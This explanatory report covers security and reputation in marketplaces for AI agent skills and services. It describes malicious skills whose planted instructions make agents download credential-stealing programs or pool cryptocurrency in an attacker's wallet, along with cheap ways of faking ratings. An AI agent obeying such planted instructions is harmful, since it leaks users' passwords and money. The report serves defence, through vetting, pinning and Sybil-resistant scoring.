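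On ClawHub, 82% of flagged skills were flagged by only one of the three scanners, mainly because the scanners detect different things. Requiring two flags there would discard many genuine warnings. Of the 206 skills with a malicious verdict, VirusTotal flagged 150 and SkillSpector only 14. Fifty of them had no scanner flags, and the final review classified them as malicious using other information, such as their origin and moderation history. An operator should keep those records even after buying better scanners.

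### What still got through

Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, looked at ClawHub from February to May 2026, after the VirusTotal scans began. It found five malicious skills that the market had not blocked.

Two skills posed as assistants for TradingView, a service for financial traders, and used the same fake-prerequisite trick as ClawHavoc. One had passed the automated audit and the other had no verdict. The trick still worked, which is surprising because the February reports had described more than 300 skills built the same way.

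A third skill contained a file too large for many scanners to process. The security company JFrog had disclosed the skill in March, but buyers could still download it in mid-May, and the market's audit page showed passes from the scanners. An operator can fix this fairly easily by holding any listing that a scanner can't read in full, instead of treating the absence of a warning as a pass.

The last two harmed users without stealing passwords. One gave financial advice and used links that earned its publisher a commission in every recommendation. The other directed agents to pool cryptocurrency in its operator's wallet so that the operator could buy a new token cheaply before anyone else. A malware scanner is unlikely to catch either one, because sending a link or making a payment is normal for an agent.

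After Unit 42 reported the five skills, OpenClaw deleted them all and banned the accounts. These examples show that a familiar trick can still work after the market has added automated checks, but they don't provide a miss rate.

### Why a pass expires

Passing a check at registration applies to the files the market examined, and a publisher can replace them later. Zenity Labs' *Attackers Target Agents via The Skill Supply Chain* describes a case on skills.sh, a skill registry run by the web-hosting company Vercel. The attacker copied the genuine skills for a tool called Paperclip and listed the copies under a similar name. The copies were harmless when they began collecting installs on 5 July 2026. On 11 July, the attacker added instructions that made agents download a credential-stealing program. The listings kept their names and install counts, and they were trending that day.

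The skills stayed up until 2 August, 22 days after the change. By then their counters showed more than 1.7 million installs, though these include repeated installs and some from before the change. The same attacker also uploaded two malicious packages to PyPI, the main public repository for Python software. Defenders spotted the first in under two hours and the second within an hour, so skill markets may have a lot to learn from older software repositories.

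An honest publisher's account can still be used to release a harmful update. In September 2026, an attacker published three malicious versions of MemOS Cloud, a memory plugin for OpenClaw, from an account that had released genuine ones. SC Media's *MemTensor npm, PyPI packages compromised with cross-platform credential stealer* reports that the releases had not gone through the project's normal publishing process, which suggests that someone had taken over the account. The malware also looked for Hugging Face credentials, which an attacker could use to upload files to a model repository under a trusted name.

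Some skills can change what they do without an update, because they fetch instructions or data each time they run. The financial adviser on ClawHub loaded a list of about 60 products from its publisher's website before answering any question. The publisher could change the recommendations at any time without touching the files the market had scanned, so a daily re-scan would find nothing new.

Harmful behaviour may also depend on a condition that does not arise in the trial. The fake Paperclip skills put the harmful command in a separate setup guide, which agents were meant to open only when they needed to install or start Paperclip. An agent tested on a machine where Paperclip was already running might never have opened the guide.

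Longer trials help only up to a point. If a skill misbehaves on one task in 50, a trial of ten randomly chosen tasks has an 18% chance of exposing it. A trial of 100 tasks has an 87% chance but, at the earlier cost estimate, raises the cost from $2.50 to $25. If only a particular customer or a future date triggers the misbehavior, even a thousand tasks may not expose it.

### Keeping approved listings safe

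A buyer can pin a skill by recording the fingerprint of the approved version and refusing to run anything else. Anyone who had pinned the harmless Paperclip skills on 5 July would have kept those versions. SC Media reports that MemOS users were likewise advised to stay on the last safe release. But pinning blocks security fixes until the buyer approves them, and it doesn't cover material that a skill fetches while running. Pinning doesn't work for a hosted model or agent either, and a later section covers how to check which model a provider serves.

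The market can also vet each update before releasing it to buyers. Daily scans leave a gap, and on 11 July the registry's 24-hour list showed 46,600 installs for the six fake Paperclip skills. Checking updates first would close that gap for anything the scanner can recognise. At the earlier estimate, language-model reviews of 3,000 updates would cost only $300 a day. A bigger problem than cost is that the checks can miss the same things in a new version that they missed in the old one.

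Permission limits reduce the damage from whatever the checks miss. A skill for summarising videos doesn't need to read password files, and a currency lookup should be able to contact only the service that supplies its rates. The agent's software has to enforce these limits, because a list of permissions in the skill's description doesn't restrict anything by itself. Liu and colleagues also point out that users tend to approve a whole skill without examining what it can do. Some skills need dangerous access to be useful. An email assistant must be able to read and send email, and that access is enough for an attacker to leak it.

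When a bad skill gets through, fast removal limits the number of new victims. Vercel and Microsoft, which owns GitHub, took down the Paperclip skills and the files behind them within 12 hours of Zenity Labs' report. The takedown didn't delete copies that users had already installed. TechRadar's *Experts warn malicious AI skills are hitting more victims than ever* notes that those users remained at risk until they removed the skills themselves. Any stolen passwords would also still work until their owners changed them.

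Bouzoukas (2026), in *If an Agent Extension Can Act as You, Marketplaces Need Minimum Duties*, proposes six requirements for any market that sells add-ons for agents:

- Verify who published each add-on and keep track of its versions.
- State in plain language what the add-on can access, and give it only the permissions it needs.
- Restrict risky actions by default.
- Give users a readable record of what ran, what access it used and what it changed.
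- Keep a working kill switch that actually stops the add-on.
- Remove abusive add-ons within a stated time and notify affected users.

Unlike taking down a listing, the kill switch and the notices would help people who had already installed a bad skill. Both require the market to know who has installed what, or the agent to check regularly for recalled skills. A kill switch is also a target for attackers, since anyone who controls it can switch off honest providers.

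Bouzoukas wants markets to publish two figures, backed by records that an independent reviewer can sample. One is the share of add-ons with a verified publisher and clear access disclosures. The other is the usual time taken to disable and remove an add-on once the market judges it malicious. This second figure depends heavily on which event the time is measured from. The Paperclip skills were removed less than 12 hours after the researchers' report but 22 days after the malicious update. A market should publish both times, because the shorter one leaves out the period when a bad skill goes unnoticed.

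## Collecting ratings and computing a score

Vetting keeps out some harmful listings, but buyers still have to choose among those that pass. Ratings let them draw on the experience of earlier buyers. To turn ratings into a score, a market has to decide who may rate, what proof of purchase they need, what scale to use and how to combine the ratings.

Xiong and colleagues list four conditions that a score must meet before buyers can rely on it in a market with cheats:

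- The records that go into an average measure the same thing on the same scale.
- A minority of dishonest raters cannot push the score wherever they like.
- Each record reflects a real transaction that other people can verify.
- Manipulating the score costs more than the manipulator gains.

They examined about 155,000 records in ERC-8004's Reputation Registry, from the same crawl as the registrations, and concluded that the registry met none of the four.

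### What one record contains

If the purchasing agent detects the mistake in clause 14, it can warn others by submitting a feedback record, which Xiong and colleagues write as *f* = (*a*, *c*, *v*, *d*, *t*₁, *t*₂). The translator's agent number is *a*, the client's address is *c*, the rating is stored as a whole number *v* with *d* as the number of decimal places, and *t*₁ and *t*₂ are optional tags. A rating of 40 for quality would have *v* = 40, *d* = 0 and the tag "quality". SATI's *Agent Reputation Guide* gives the example of 99.77% uptime, which a monitoring service would submit as *v* = 9977 with *d* = 2.

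The contract itself sets *c* to the address of the account that sent the transaction, so nobody can post a rating from another person's address without stealing its key (QuickNode, *ERC-8004 Reputation Registry*, 2026). Only the address that left a rating can withdraw it.

A rating from a genuine address doesn't prove that the client bought anything. QuickNode's *Feedback #1* (2026) shows that a client gave an agent on Ethereum 80 points and no tags the day after the registry launched. The comment reads, "The way they've standardized agent interactions is going to change the industry." It mentions no job and could easily be praise for the standard itself.

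### Who may rate

A market can accept ratings from anyone, from clients the provider approves, from paying customers, or from a few raters it trusts. ERC-8004's drafts required the provider's approval, but its live contracts dropped that requirement. According to the later draft on Ethereum's site, approval only partly reduces spam, since a provider can approve its own fake clients.

The remaining ban on ratings from owners and operators works by comparing addresses, so an owner can get around it by sending a little money to a new wallet and rating the agent from there. A rival can also fund a new wallet and use it to leave bad ratings.

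Buyers can still choose whose ratings to count, because the registry's summary function requires the caller to list the client addresses to include. SATI suggests, for example, trusting a particular monitoring service for reports on whether an agent's server responds. Relying on a chosen rater works well for uptime, because one monitor can check thousands of agents and anyone can repeat the check. It's harder for legal translation, where the buyer needs raters who would notice a reversed liability cap. The protocol's developers expect services that rate the raters to emerge, but Xiong and colleagues found none so far.

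A strict list of raters may also leave no ratings to average. OB-David's *Does ERC-8004 Form an Agent-to-Agent Trust Network?* found that about 95% of agents on Ethereum had received no client feedback by 9 June 2026. Of the 1,652 that had, 1,473 had feedback from one client, and only 35 had feedback from more than four. Feedback is more common on Base, where Xiong and colleagues counted 28,592 rated agents, or 56% of those registered.

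### What proof of a purchase to require

Few clients attach evidence of a purchase to their ERC-8004 ratings. Xiong and colleagues looked for proof of payment or a reference to an A2A or MCP task, and found neither for 98.7% of records on Ethereum, 99.3% on Base and 100% on BNB Smart Chain.

Some clients might have paid without attaching proof, so the researchers also looked for payments by Base reviewers. Only 6.2% of them had ever sent anyone a dollar stablecoin payment of the type x402 uses, and this group wrote 5.1% of the feedback. The others could have used free services or paid by other means, but nothing in the payment data supports their ratings.

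Xiong and colleagues recommend requiring every record to point to a settled payment or a confirmed task. As a first step, the registry could report how many of an agent's ratings have such evidence and how many don't. The contract would also have to check the evidence, because a client can currently write anything in the payment field.

Matching a rating to a paid job is hard on an open network. Several agents can share one payout wallet, so a payment to that wallet may not show which agent did the work. Other payments go first to an escrow contract, which holds the money until the client accepts the work, and the deposit doesn't identify the provider. A marketplace with its own checkout avoids most of these problems because it can number each order and accept one rating per order.

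Proof of payment also doesn't stop the translator from paying itself for fake jobs. With a 5% commission, each rating from a fake $9 job would cost it $0.45, so twenty ratings would cost $9. But if all ratings count equally regardless of the job's price, the translator can buy twenty one-cent jobs instead and pay a total of one cent in commission.

Weighting ratings by the amount paid would close that gap, and Xiong and colleagues suggest something similar. At a 5% commission, fake ratings with the weight of $180 in sales would cost the translator $9, whether the sales were split into twenty jobs or 18,000. But one large customer can then outvote hundreds of small ones, even if the small ones know more about the work a new buyer needs.

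### What scale to use

The purchasing agent and another client might both be delighted with a translator. If one rates it 5 out of 5 and the other rates it 100 out of 100, both under the tag "review", the average is 52.5.

The 19 "review" records on Ethereum have a median of 4, but a quarter of them are 86 or higher, which suggests that some clients used a five-point scale and others a hundred-point one. The tag "reachable" is supposed to mean yes or no, but its values on Ethereum go up to 65. On Base, 730 records contain an agent's revenues, typically in the thousands. In an average over all tags, an agent with $1,600 in revenue would score sixteen times as high as one with a perfect quality rating of 100.

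The standard's developers left the tags open so that people could report prices, delays and investment returns through the same contract. That makes sense for storing the data, but it becomes a problem when a website combines everything into one number. A code-writing agent can be both excellent and expensive, for example, and QuickNode recommends keeping separate scores for quality and price.

Star ratings can cause problems even after they are converted to points. SATI's guide converts one star to 20 points and five stars to 100, so a customer who rates through a website can't give less than 20, but an attacker who writes directly to the contract can give zero.

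Xiong and colleagues propose a public list that gives each tag a unit, a permitted range and a direction, meaning whether higher or lower is better. The contract would reject values outside the range, and one tag would be reserved for an overall rating. The direction matters because a formula can otherwise reward worse performance. QuickNode's *Reputation formula (v1.3)*, which produces the scores on its agent explorer, accepts any "responseTime" value between 0 and 100 as a rating, but the standard's example gives response time in milliseconds. An agent that reports 20 milliseconds would therefore score 20, while a slower one that reports 90 would score 90.

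### How many fake ratings it takes

Suppose an agent has *n* ratings averaging *m*, and a buyer only hires agents averaging at least *T*. How many top ratings, *k*, does a cheat need to add for the agent to qualify?

The existing ratings add up to *nm*. Adding *k* ratings at the maximum, *v*ₘₐₓ, gives a total of *nm* + *kv*ₘₐₓ over *n* + *k* records. The new average reaches the threshold when

(*nm* + *kv*ₘₐₓ) / (*n* + *k*) ≥ *T*.

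Multiplying out and collecting the terms with *k* on one side gives

*k* = *n*(*T* − *m*) / (*v*ₘₐₓ − *T*), rounded up.

For an agent with 20 ratings averaging 80, a threshold of 90 and a maximum of 100, *k* is 20 × 10 / 10 = 20. Xiong and colleagues put the median fee for one feedback record at $0.0027 on Base, $0.0042 on BNB Smart Chain and $0.055 on Ethereum, so 20 records would cost about five cents on Base and $1.10 on Ethereum. Posting each record from a separate address would add a small transfer fee per address.

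The price of faking a high score rises slowly with the number of honest ratings. An agent with 1,000 ratings averaging 80 would need 1,000 fake top ratings to reach 90, which cost $2.70 on Base. The median agent on each chain needs only one, and between 68% and 88% of agents need no more than five.

Sabotage is even cheaper. To pull the average of *n* ratings down from *m* to *T*, an attacker needs to add *n*(*m* − *T*) / *T* zeros, rounded up. Three zeros would lower the average of 20 ratings from 90 to about 78 and cost less than one cent on Base.

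These calculations assume a maximum of 100, which ERC-8004 doesn't enforce. The contract accepts numbers from −10³⁸ to 10³⁸, so one record can set the average to anything. To move the average of *n* records from *m* to *T*, the new record's value must be (*n* + 1)*T* − *nm*. In the first example that is 21 × 90 − 20 × 80, or 290. The most-rated agent in Xiong and colleagues' data has 1,552 records averaging 99.9, and they calculate that a single rating of about −155,000 would reduce that average to zero.

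Such attacks cost little, but it is less clear whether they are profitable. Among Base agents whose payments the researchers could trace, the median agent had received $0.70, or 259 times the fee for one rating. Past income is only a rough guide to what a better score would earn, and the researchers did not measure whether manipulated scores led to losses. Still, one extra $9 translation would pay for the five-cent attack many times over.

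The protocol's developers expect websites and other services to choose reliable raters, select the right tags and calculate their own scores. They never offered the raw average as a trust signal, and they warn in the specification that fake identities can distort unfiltered summaries. Xiong and colleagues accept this division of labour but argue that each part still has gaps, because nobody vets the raters, ratings under one tag can use different scales, and outside services rely on the same doubtful records.

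Other services may also copy the average without the warning. HOL's *HCS-25 (Signal)*, a format for sharing information about agents, stores an agent's average ERC-8004 score and its number of ratings. A buyer can't tell from those two figures whether fifty ratings came from fifty clients or from one.

### Mean, median and capped average

A median is the middle value once the ratings are in order, so a few extreme values may barely change it. Xiong and colleagues recommend either a median or a trimmed mean, which drops some of the highest and lowest ratings before averaging. They also recommend limiting each value to its tag's range and capping how much one reviewer can contribute. On Base, they found that one reviewer had rated the same agent 1,181 times.

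The table compares three ways of combining ratings. The agent begins with twenty honest ratings, five each of 70, 77, 83 and 90. The capped average limits values to 100 and gives each address one vote.

| Ratings added | Mean | Median | Capped average |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 80 | 80 | 80 |
| One rating of 290 | 90 | 83 | 81 |
| Twenty ratings of 100 from one address | 90 | 95 | 81 |
| Twenty ratings of 100 from twenty addresses | 90 | 95 | 90 |
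| Three ratings of 0 from three addresses | 70 | 77 | 70 |

The median handles the extreme value and the zeros best or nearly best, but it does worse than the mean against many fake top ratings, because an attacker who submits half of the records controls the median. The capped average stops a single busy reviewer but not an attack from twenty addresses. An operator could combine the two methods by giving each address one vote and then taking the median, which would leave the twenty-address attack as the only serious one in the table. No averaging rule can fix that, because the formula would receive the same inputs if the ratings came from twenty ordinary customers.

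QuickNode's formula shows how rewarding variety among reviewers can go wrong. It gives 50% of the weight to ratings, 15% to independent validation, 20% to "sybil resistance" and 15% to "reliability". Sybil resistance is the number of distinct client addresses divided by the number of ratings, and reliability is the share of feedback that clients haven't withdrawn. On networks without the Validation Registry, the weights for ratings, sybil resistance and reliability rise to about 59%, 24% and 18%.

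Suppose our translator sets up fifty addresses on Base and uses them to rate itself, half at 96 and half at 100, all under a popular tag such as "trust". Its ratings average 98, and it gets the full 100 for sybil resistance and for reliability. For about 14 cents in rating fees, it ends up with a score of 99 and the formula's "high" confidence label. Suppose an honest translator has ten customers who left five ratings each, averaging 90. Ten addresses for fifty ratings gives it a sybil resistance of 20 and an overall score of 75. The honest translator loses points for having repeat customers, even though they are some of the best evidence a provider can have.

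The formula does have two filters against fake ratings. It cuts an agent's average by three-quarters if twenty or more ratings are almost identical, which is why the translator mixed 96s with 100s. It also ignores an agent's ratings under a tag if that agent accounts for more than 30% of the tag's records, which an agent can avoid by using a popular tag. QuickNode also describes a penalty for wallets with little history, but the published formula has no such term. To its credit, QuickNode publishes the whole calculation, so anyone can find these weaknesses. It also tells buyers to ignore the score of any agent with fewer than five ratings or validations.

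### Spotting coordinated raters

If addresses are free to create, a market needs a way to tell which ones belong to the same owner. Xiong and colleagues looked for these links by tracing how each reviewer's wallet was first funded. A new wallet needs some of the blockchain's own currency to pay fees, and the first transfer into it stays on record. If the first funder was also a reviewer with an earlier funder, they kept tracing back. They flagged reviewers whose trails led to the same source.

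| | Ethereum | BNB Smart Chain | Base |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewers | 618 | 76 | 3,073 |
| Reviewers flagged | 73.5% | 59.2% | 90.6% |
| Feedback flagged | 41.4% | 96.3% | 92.6% |
| Rated agents with no feedback left after removal | 15.8% | 77.9% | 86.8% |
| Median score shift where some feedback remained | +11.0 | −9.1 | −0.2 |

A positive shift means the flagged feedback had raised the score. On Ethereum, the typical affected agent lost 11 points once the researchers removed that feedback. Among agents with a working registration file and a declared service, which buyers are most likely to hire, the median loss was almost 16 points.

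The negative figure for BNB Smart Chain looks odd, since few people would pay to lower their own agents' scores. A group of twenty reviewer wallets there may explain part of it. They left 21,863 ratings, 73% of which were exactly 70. A script that gives most agents 70 lowers the score of any agent that other clients had rated higher, even if nobody intended harm.

A shared funder is a reason to look closer but doesn't prove fraud. The paper's abstract says the flagged reviewers showed "coordinated Sybil behavior", while Zhang and colleagues more cautiously call them participants in "candidate coordinated campaigns". The cautious wording is better because an exchange may send the first coins to thousands of customers who have never met, and a platform may open and fund a wallet for every user. Xiong and colleagues excluded smart contracts as funders, but they do not report excluding exchanges'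 or platforms' ordinary accounts.

Their payment data give some reason to worry about such mistakes. Of the 770 Base records with a payment proof, 669 point to a real payment, and all but one of those payments went through the escrow contract of a single service, the Agent Commerce Protocol. The funding test flagged 713 of the 770, so it flagged at least 612 of the 669 with real payments. Some of those clients may have been providers paying themselves, but others may have been genuine customers whose wallets came from the same platform.

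Wallets' behaviour can settle some of these cases. On Base, one operator funded 80 wallets through a contract. Each wallet rated ten agents 100, and 79 made no transactions after that. It is hard to think of an innocent reason for this. The main funding test would have missed these wallets because it ignores contracts. It would also miss an attacker who took the extra trouble to fund every wallet from a different source.

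The result depends heavily on the counting method. In *Most ERC-8004 reputation is manufactured*, TrustAgent, a company that sells agent scores, checked 150 randomly chosen agents on Base and flagged only 8.8% of their feedback. TrustAgent attributes the gap between the counts to a few heavily rated agents, which dominate any count of records but rarely appear in a random sample of agents. That can't be the whole explanation, because Xiong and colleagues flagged at least some feedback for 96.2% of all rated agents on Base.

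TrustAgent also reports that by 28 July 2026 a single agent held 280,882 of the 374,082 records on Base, all from 62 addresses. That leaves about 93,000 records for all other agents, but Xiong and colleagues had already counted almost 123,000 in May, when no agent had more than 1,552. Nobody can delete a record from the blockchain, so at least one count must be wrong.

Operators can use funding data to limit reviewers' influence without accusing anyone. Xiong and colleagues recommend capping the combined weight of reviewers who share a funder, and stopping an owner's funding group from rating the owner's agents. If the shared funder turns out to be an exchange, its customers' ratings count for too little, but nobody gets banned. Later sections cover methods that use the wider network of links between accounts, and deposits that raters lose if they lie.

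### Downloads and stars

Markets for add-ons and models often show download counts or stars instead of ratings. These serve the same purpose but lack most of the safeguards. Each download raises the count by one, and a dissatisfied user can't lower it. Downloading may not require an account. Starring a product usually does, but accounts are free, and users can star one they have never used.

A total, such as a download count, is also easier to inflate than an average. Every extra download makes a package look more popular, but an agent with a perfect average can't raise it with another top rating.

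The security company JFrog spent six months following a group that exploited this on npm, the main public repository for JavaScript packages. According to *Reputation Radar #12* (Reput.io, 2026), the group published about two dozen malicious packages that posed as mathematics and finance libraries. The packages showed more than 370 million downloads in total, but almost none came from real people. The group had set up throwaway GitHub projects that only reinstalled the packages, day after day. It stole about €250,000 in cryptocurrency before the packages came down.

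The install counts of the fake Paperclip skills also included repeat installs. A market could publish the number of distinct accounts that still use an add-on after a month, and leave out automated installs where it can recognise them. This would have made the npm trick harder, though a patient attacker could still keep thousands of free accounts active. For add-ons that aren't free, the number of paying customers is better, but all of these counts, even when accurate, measure only popularity.

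### When honest ratings are nearly all high

Scores can also become uninformative without any cheating. People often give top marks for acceptable work because a low mark can lose the seller business and start an argument. Once most sellers have top marks, an honest 80 out of 100 looks like a complaint, which pushes ratings up further. Social pressure doesn't affect a buyer's software agent in this way, but the agent can still give full marks to faulty work because it didn't detect the fault.

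The translators from the first section show how much this matters. One is right 95% of the time and the other 60%, and buyers notice one error in ten. Suppose every buyer gives 0 if it notices an error and 100 otherwise. The careful translator receives a zero for 0.5% of its jobs and averages 99.5. The careless one receives a zero for 4% and averages 96. Their scores differ by only 3.5 points, although their accuracy differs by 35 percentage points.

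After each translator has done twenty jobs, the careless one still has a 44% chance of a perfect record. The median rating would be 100 for both, so it can't distinguish them. A score designed to resist extreme values can discard the few bad ratings that carry nearly all the information.

Ratings from two blockchains suggest that high scores can be poor at distinguishing between providers. Xiong and colleagues found 159 agents with ratings on both BNB Smart Chain and Base. Nearly all scored between 90 and 100 on BNB Smart Chain, but their scores on Base ranged from 40 to 100, and the two sets of scores were uncorrelated. The researchers attributed the high scores to inflation, though fake ratings could explain some of them, since much of the feedback on both chains was flagged.

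Showing how a provider ranks among its competitors can spread out scores that bunch near the top, but it also magnifies differences due to chance. Collecting ratings only for jobs that somebody has checked in full would help more. In the example, checked jobs would give average scores of 95 and 60, and twenty would usually be enough to tell the translators apart. But a full check means having the contract translated again, and few buyers would spend another $9 on a $9 job to inform strangers. The market would have to pay for the checks or find someone else to do them.

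## Limiting the weight of fake identities

Since averaging ratings doesn't separate fake customers from real ones, a market can also use the links between accounts, such as who has paid whom and whose work each account has praised. The accounts and links form a graph. An attacker can invent links as easily as ratings, so the market has to decide which links to give any weight.

### Why a score needs a starting point

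*Sybilproof reputation mechanisms* (Cheng and Friedman, 2005) proved that no symmetric score can resist Sybil attacks. A score is symmetric if it depends only on the pattern of links, not on which account is in which position. Averages, download counts and QuickNode's formula are all symmetric.

A provider can defeat a symmetric score by copying the rating graph. Suppose a market has 1,000 accounts and 20,000 ratings, and our careless translator ranks near the bottom. It opens 1,000 new accounts, pairs each with an existing one, and has the new accounts rate each other exactly as their counterparts did. At the median fee on Base, this costs $54. The market now has two identical halves, so a symmetric score must rate the top provider in each half equally, and the translator owns one of them. Another symmetric formula would not help, because the copy reproduces whatever pattern the formula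 measures.

The solution is to measure trust from a chosen starting point, such as the buyer's own account or a few accounts the operator trusts. Only the original half contains that starting point, so the copies gain trust only if someone in the original half has paid or praised one of them. If the starting point is the buyer, two buyers can get different scores for the same provider, which is awkward if the operator wants to show one score to everyone.

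### EigenTrust: passing trust along

*The EigenTrust Algorithm for Reputation Management in P2P Networks* (Kamvar, Schlosser and Garcia-Molina, 2003) presents a reputation score for file-sharing networks, where strangers often sent fake or infected files. Members trust those who sent them good files and extend some trust to anyone those senders trust.

Each member *i* starts with its own experience of member *j*. The number of good downloads minus the number of bad ones is *s*ᵢⱼ. EigenTrust replaces negative values with zero and divides by the member's total:

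*c*ᵢⱼ = max(*s*ᵢⱼ, 0) / Σⱼ max(*s*ᵢⱼ, 0)

Every member therefore has exactly one unit of trust to hand out, and exaggerated praise gains nothing. A member that trusts nobody gives its unit to the pre-trusted members, a small group chosen in advance. The following rule then updates everyone's score:

*t*⁽ᵏ⁺¹⁾ = (1 − *a*) *C*ᵀ*t*⁽ᵏ⁾ + *a p*

Here *t* is the list of scores, *C* is the table of all the *c*ᵢⱼ, and *p* is one unit of trust divided among the pre-trusted members. In each round, a fraction *a* of all trust returns to the pre-trusted members, and members pass the rest on to those they trust. The rounds continue until the scores settle, which took fewer than ten rounds in a simulated network of 1,000 members.

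Take three accounts and set *a* to 0.2. A is a pre-trusted buyer, B is the careful translator and C is the careless one. A's experience gives B 0.8 of its trust and C 0.2. B trusts only A, and C trusts nobody, so C's unit also goes to A. The settled scores satisfy three equations:

- *t*_A = 0.8 (*t*_B + *t*_C) + 0.2
- *t*_B = 0.8 × 0.8 *t*_A
- *t*_C = 0.8 × 0.2 *t*_A

The first row of the table gives the solution. The other rows show what happens when C creates fake accounts that exchange praise only with C.

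| | A | B | C | C's fakes, together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No fakes | 0.56 | 0.36 | 0.09 | None |
| One fake | 0.41 | 0.26 | 0.18 | 0.15 |
| 1,000 fakes | 0.41 | 0.26 | 0.18 | 0.15 |
| One fake, and the operator pre-trusts both A and C | 0.20 | 0.13 | 0.37 | 0.30 |

The first fake doubles C's score, because C now keeps trust circulating in its own group instead of returning it to A. Another 999 fakes add nothing. All of the group's trust comes from A through C, so if A had never been satisfied with C's work, the whole group would score zero.

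In the last row, the operator has chosen badly, and C scores almost three times as high as the careful translator. Kamvar and colleagues call the pre-trusted members essential and suggest choosing very few of them, such as the network's designers.

In a simulated network with 63 honest members, three of them pre-trusted, the method kept fake downloads to about 10% even when independent attackers made up 70% of the network. Most of those fakes came from honest members who passed on bad files by mistake. This assumes that the network computes the scores correctly. In the version where members compute each other's scores and settle disagreements by majority vote, a coordinated group with over 40% of the members could influence the scores. A market operator that runs the calculation itself avoids this problem.

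EigenTrust also assumes that members who supply good files give honest ratings. An attacker can run some accounts that behave well and use them to praise others that cheat. In an AI market, the owner of a reliable currency lookup service could use the trust that service earns to recommend a bad translator they also own.

### Maximum flow: a limit on what can cross the boundary

Maximum flow is the most trust that can travel from the buyer to a provider through links of limited capacity. Suppose two links, each with a capacity of $10, connect honest accounts to an attacker's accounts. The attacker can open any number of accounts and set the capacity between them at $1,000, but no more than $20 can reach any of them from the honest side. In general, the maximum flow equals the smallest total capacity of links whose removal would separate the buyer from the provider. Invented accounts can't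 increase it unless honest parties extend more trust to the attacker's accounts or, in some designs, receive money from them.

Ansley Post, Vijit Shah and Alan Mislove applied this to online marketplaces in *Bazaar* (2011). As Ramji and colleagues describe it, Bazaar classified a proposed purchase as safe or risky by comparing its price with the maximum flow from buyer to seller, based on past payments. It also reserved the capacity a purchase used and removed that capacity permanently if the buyer reported fraud.

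Those reservations matter because, under maximum flow alone, many fake accounts can profit together even though none can score higher than the account that created it, as Stannat, Ileri and colleagues point out in *Achieving Sybil-Proofness in Distributed Work Systems* (2021). If the translator has earned a flow of $20, it can put fifty new accounts behind its old one, and each also gets a flow of $20. A market that treats each account's score as a separate spending limit then risks $1,000 based on $20 of trust.

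### Anduin: ranking providers by payment history

*Anduin* uses existing payment records, so buyers don't have to leave ratings and providers don't have to lock up money. It links a buyer to an unfamiliar provider through a route of four accounts:

- The buyer is our purchasing agent, which has paid a document-scanning service $10.
- The scanning service is the known provider.
- The co-user is another company's agent that has also paid the scanning service.
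- The candidate is a translator that the co-user has paid but our buyer hasn't.

If the co-user paid the scanning service $4 and the translator $100, its payments add at most $4 to the translator's rating. The limit is $4 rather than $100 because a fake co-user can pay its owner's translator $100 and lose only the transaction fee, but it can't recover the $4 it paid to an honest scanning service. Ramji and colleagues prove that an attacker who spends *m* dollars with the buyer's known providers can give its own provider a rating of at most *m*, however many fakes it uses.

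They propose three ratings, which differ in how co-users share the buyer's own spending. In their example, the buyer has paid the known provider $4. One co-user has paid $8 each to the known provider and the candidate, and another has paid $1 to each.

- The flow rating is the ordinary maximum flow. Both co-users share the buyer's $4, so the candidate scores 4.
- The summed rating gives each co-user its own copy of the buyer's $4. The larger co-user contributes 4 and the smaller one 1, for a score of 5.
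- The amplified rating pools the two copies, which makes $8 available. The larger co-user can use all of it, so the candidate scores 8.

The flow rating has the strictest limit, because no candidate can score more than the buyer has spent. But many candidates reach that limit, so the rating produced ties for 78% of the buyers tested. The researchers relaxed the limit for this reason.

The test of the ratings used 90 days of payments, up to 21 June 2026, from the x402 dataset described in the first section, and checked which new provider each buyer paid first in the following 30 days. Only 813 of 136,646 buyers paid an established provider they hadn't used before, so the results describe about 0.6% of buyers. The average buyer had 381 candidates, so a random guess would be right about 0.3% of the time.

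The table compares the ratings with two simpler methods, ranking providers by overall usage and counting the co-users who paid them. The dollar columns show the minimum an attacker would have to spend to get one provider into first place, the top five or the top 25 for all 813 buyers. These buyers had spent $41,331 in total.

| Method | Correct first prediction | First place | Top 5 | Top 25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
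| Overall usage | 3.7% | $217,539 | $7,350 | $310 |
| Number of co-users | 23.2% | $358 | $138 | $50 |
| Flow rating | 4.8% | $4,673 | $2,420 | $898 |
| Summed rating | 20.0% | $4,330 | $1,420 | $494 |
| Amplified rating | 22.8% | $8,259 | $1,661 | $554 |

The paper's headline results compare Anduin's accuracy with one baseline and its attack cost with another. Under a different weighting of payments, Anduin's amplified rating predicts 23.6% of first choices correctly, against 3.7% for overall usage. Attacking it costs 20% of the buyers' combined spending, against 0.9% for counting co-users. But counting co-users predicts 23.2% of first choices correctly, so Anduin is hardly more accurate than this simple method. Its advantage over that method is that taking first place costs an attacker 23 times as much.

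That advantage shrinks if buyers choose from a longer list. An attacker can reach every buyer's top five for $1,661, or 4% of what the buyers had spent. The attacker can also target only the biggest spenders. Taking first place for the largest buyer alone, who had spent $12,612, costs $291, and the attacker could easily recover that from a few weeks of the buyer's business.

Each candidate's rating is also calculated separately, which reopens the gap that Stannat and colleagues describe. The same $4 paid to the scanning service can support a $4 rating for any number of the attacker's translators. Apart from extra fees, filling the top ten might therefore cost little more than placing one provider in it. The published costs cover only one dishonest provider at a time.

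The attacker may also get some value from the spending. The scanning service still scans documents for its $4, so an attacker that needs scans anyway becomes a co-user at no extra cost.

A more serious weakness is the assumption that all the buyer's known providers are honest. Suppose the translator's owner also runs a currency lookup on which our buyer has spent $5, a cent at a time. The owner can create fake co-users that pay both the lookup and the translator, and get all of that money back. Each fake co-user could raise the translator's summed rating by as much as $5 for two transaction fees, or about 3.4 cents at the paper's average. The amplified rating has the same problem. The flow rating is less vulnerable, because the lookup can't pass on more than the $5 the buyer spent there.

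Anduin also predicts a provider's future business rather than the quality of its work. Our purchasing agent paid for its translation before anyone noticed the problem with clause 14, so the payment would count in the translator's favour. Anduin doesn't accept complaints. In the data, 51% of buyer–provider pairs had only one payment, and some of those buyers may have left because they were disappointed. Ramji and colleagues got better predictions (25.5%) by counting the separate days on which a buyer paid. This gives more weight to returning customers and forces an attacker to wait, though the researchers couldn't estimate how much the wait would cost the attacker.

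All four researchers did the study at Circle, which issues USDC, the stablecoin that most x402 payments use. Circle benefits if payment histories become valuable, so an independent test would be welcome, preferably one that checks the quality of the work delivered as well as the next purchase.

### AgentValve: limiting how much buyers can lose

AgentValve focuses on how much money buyers can safely send a provider, more than on which provider to choose. Zhang and colleagues build on Bazaar's reservations and put them in a smart contract that allows a payment only if enough trust capacity connects the buyer to the provider.

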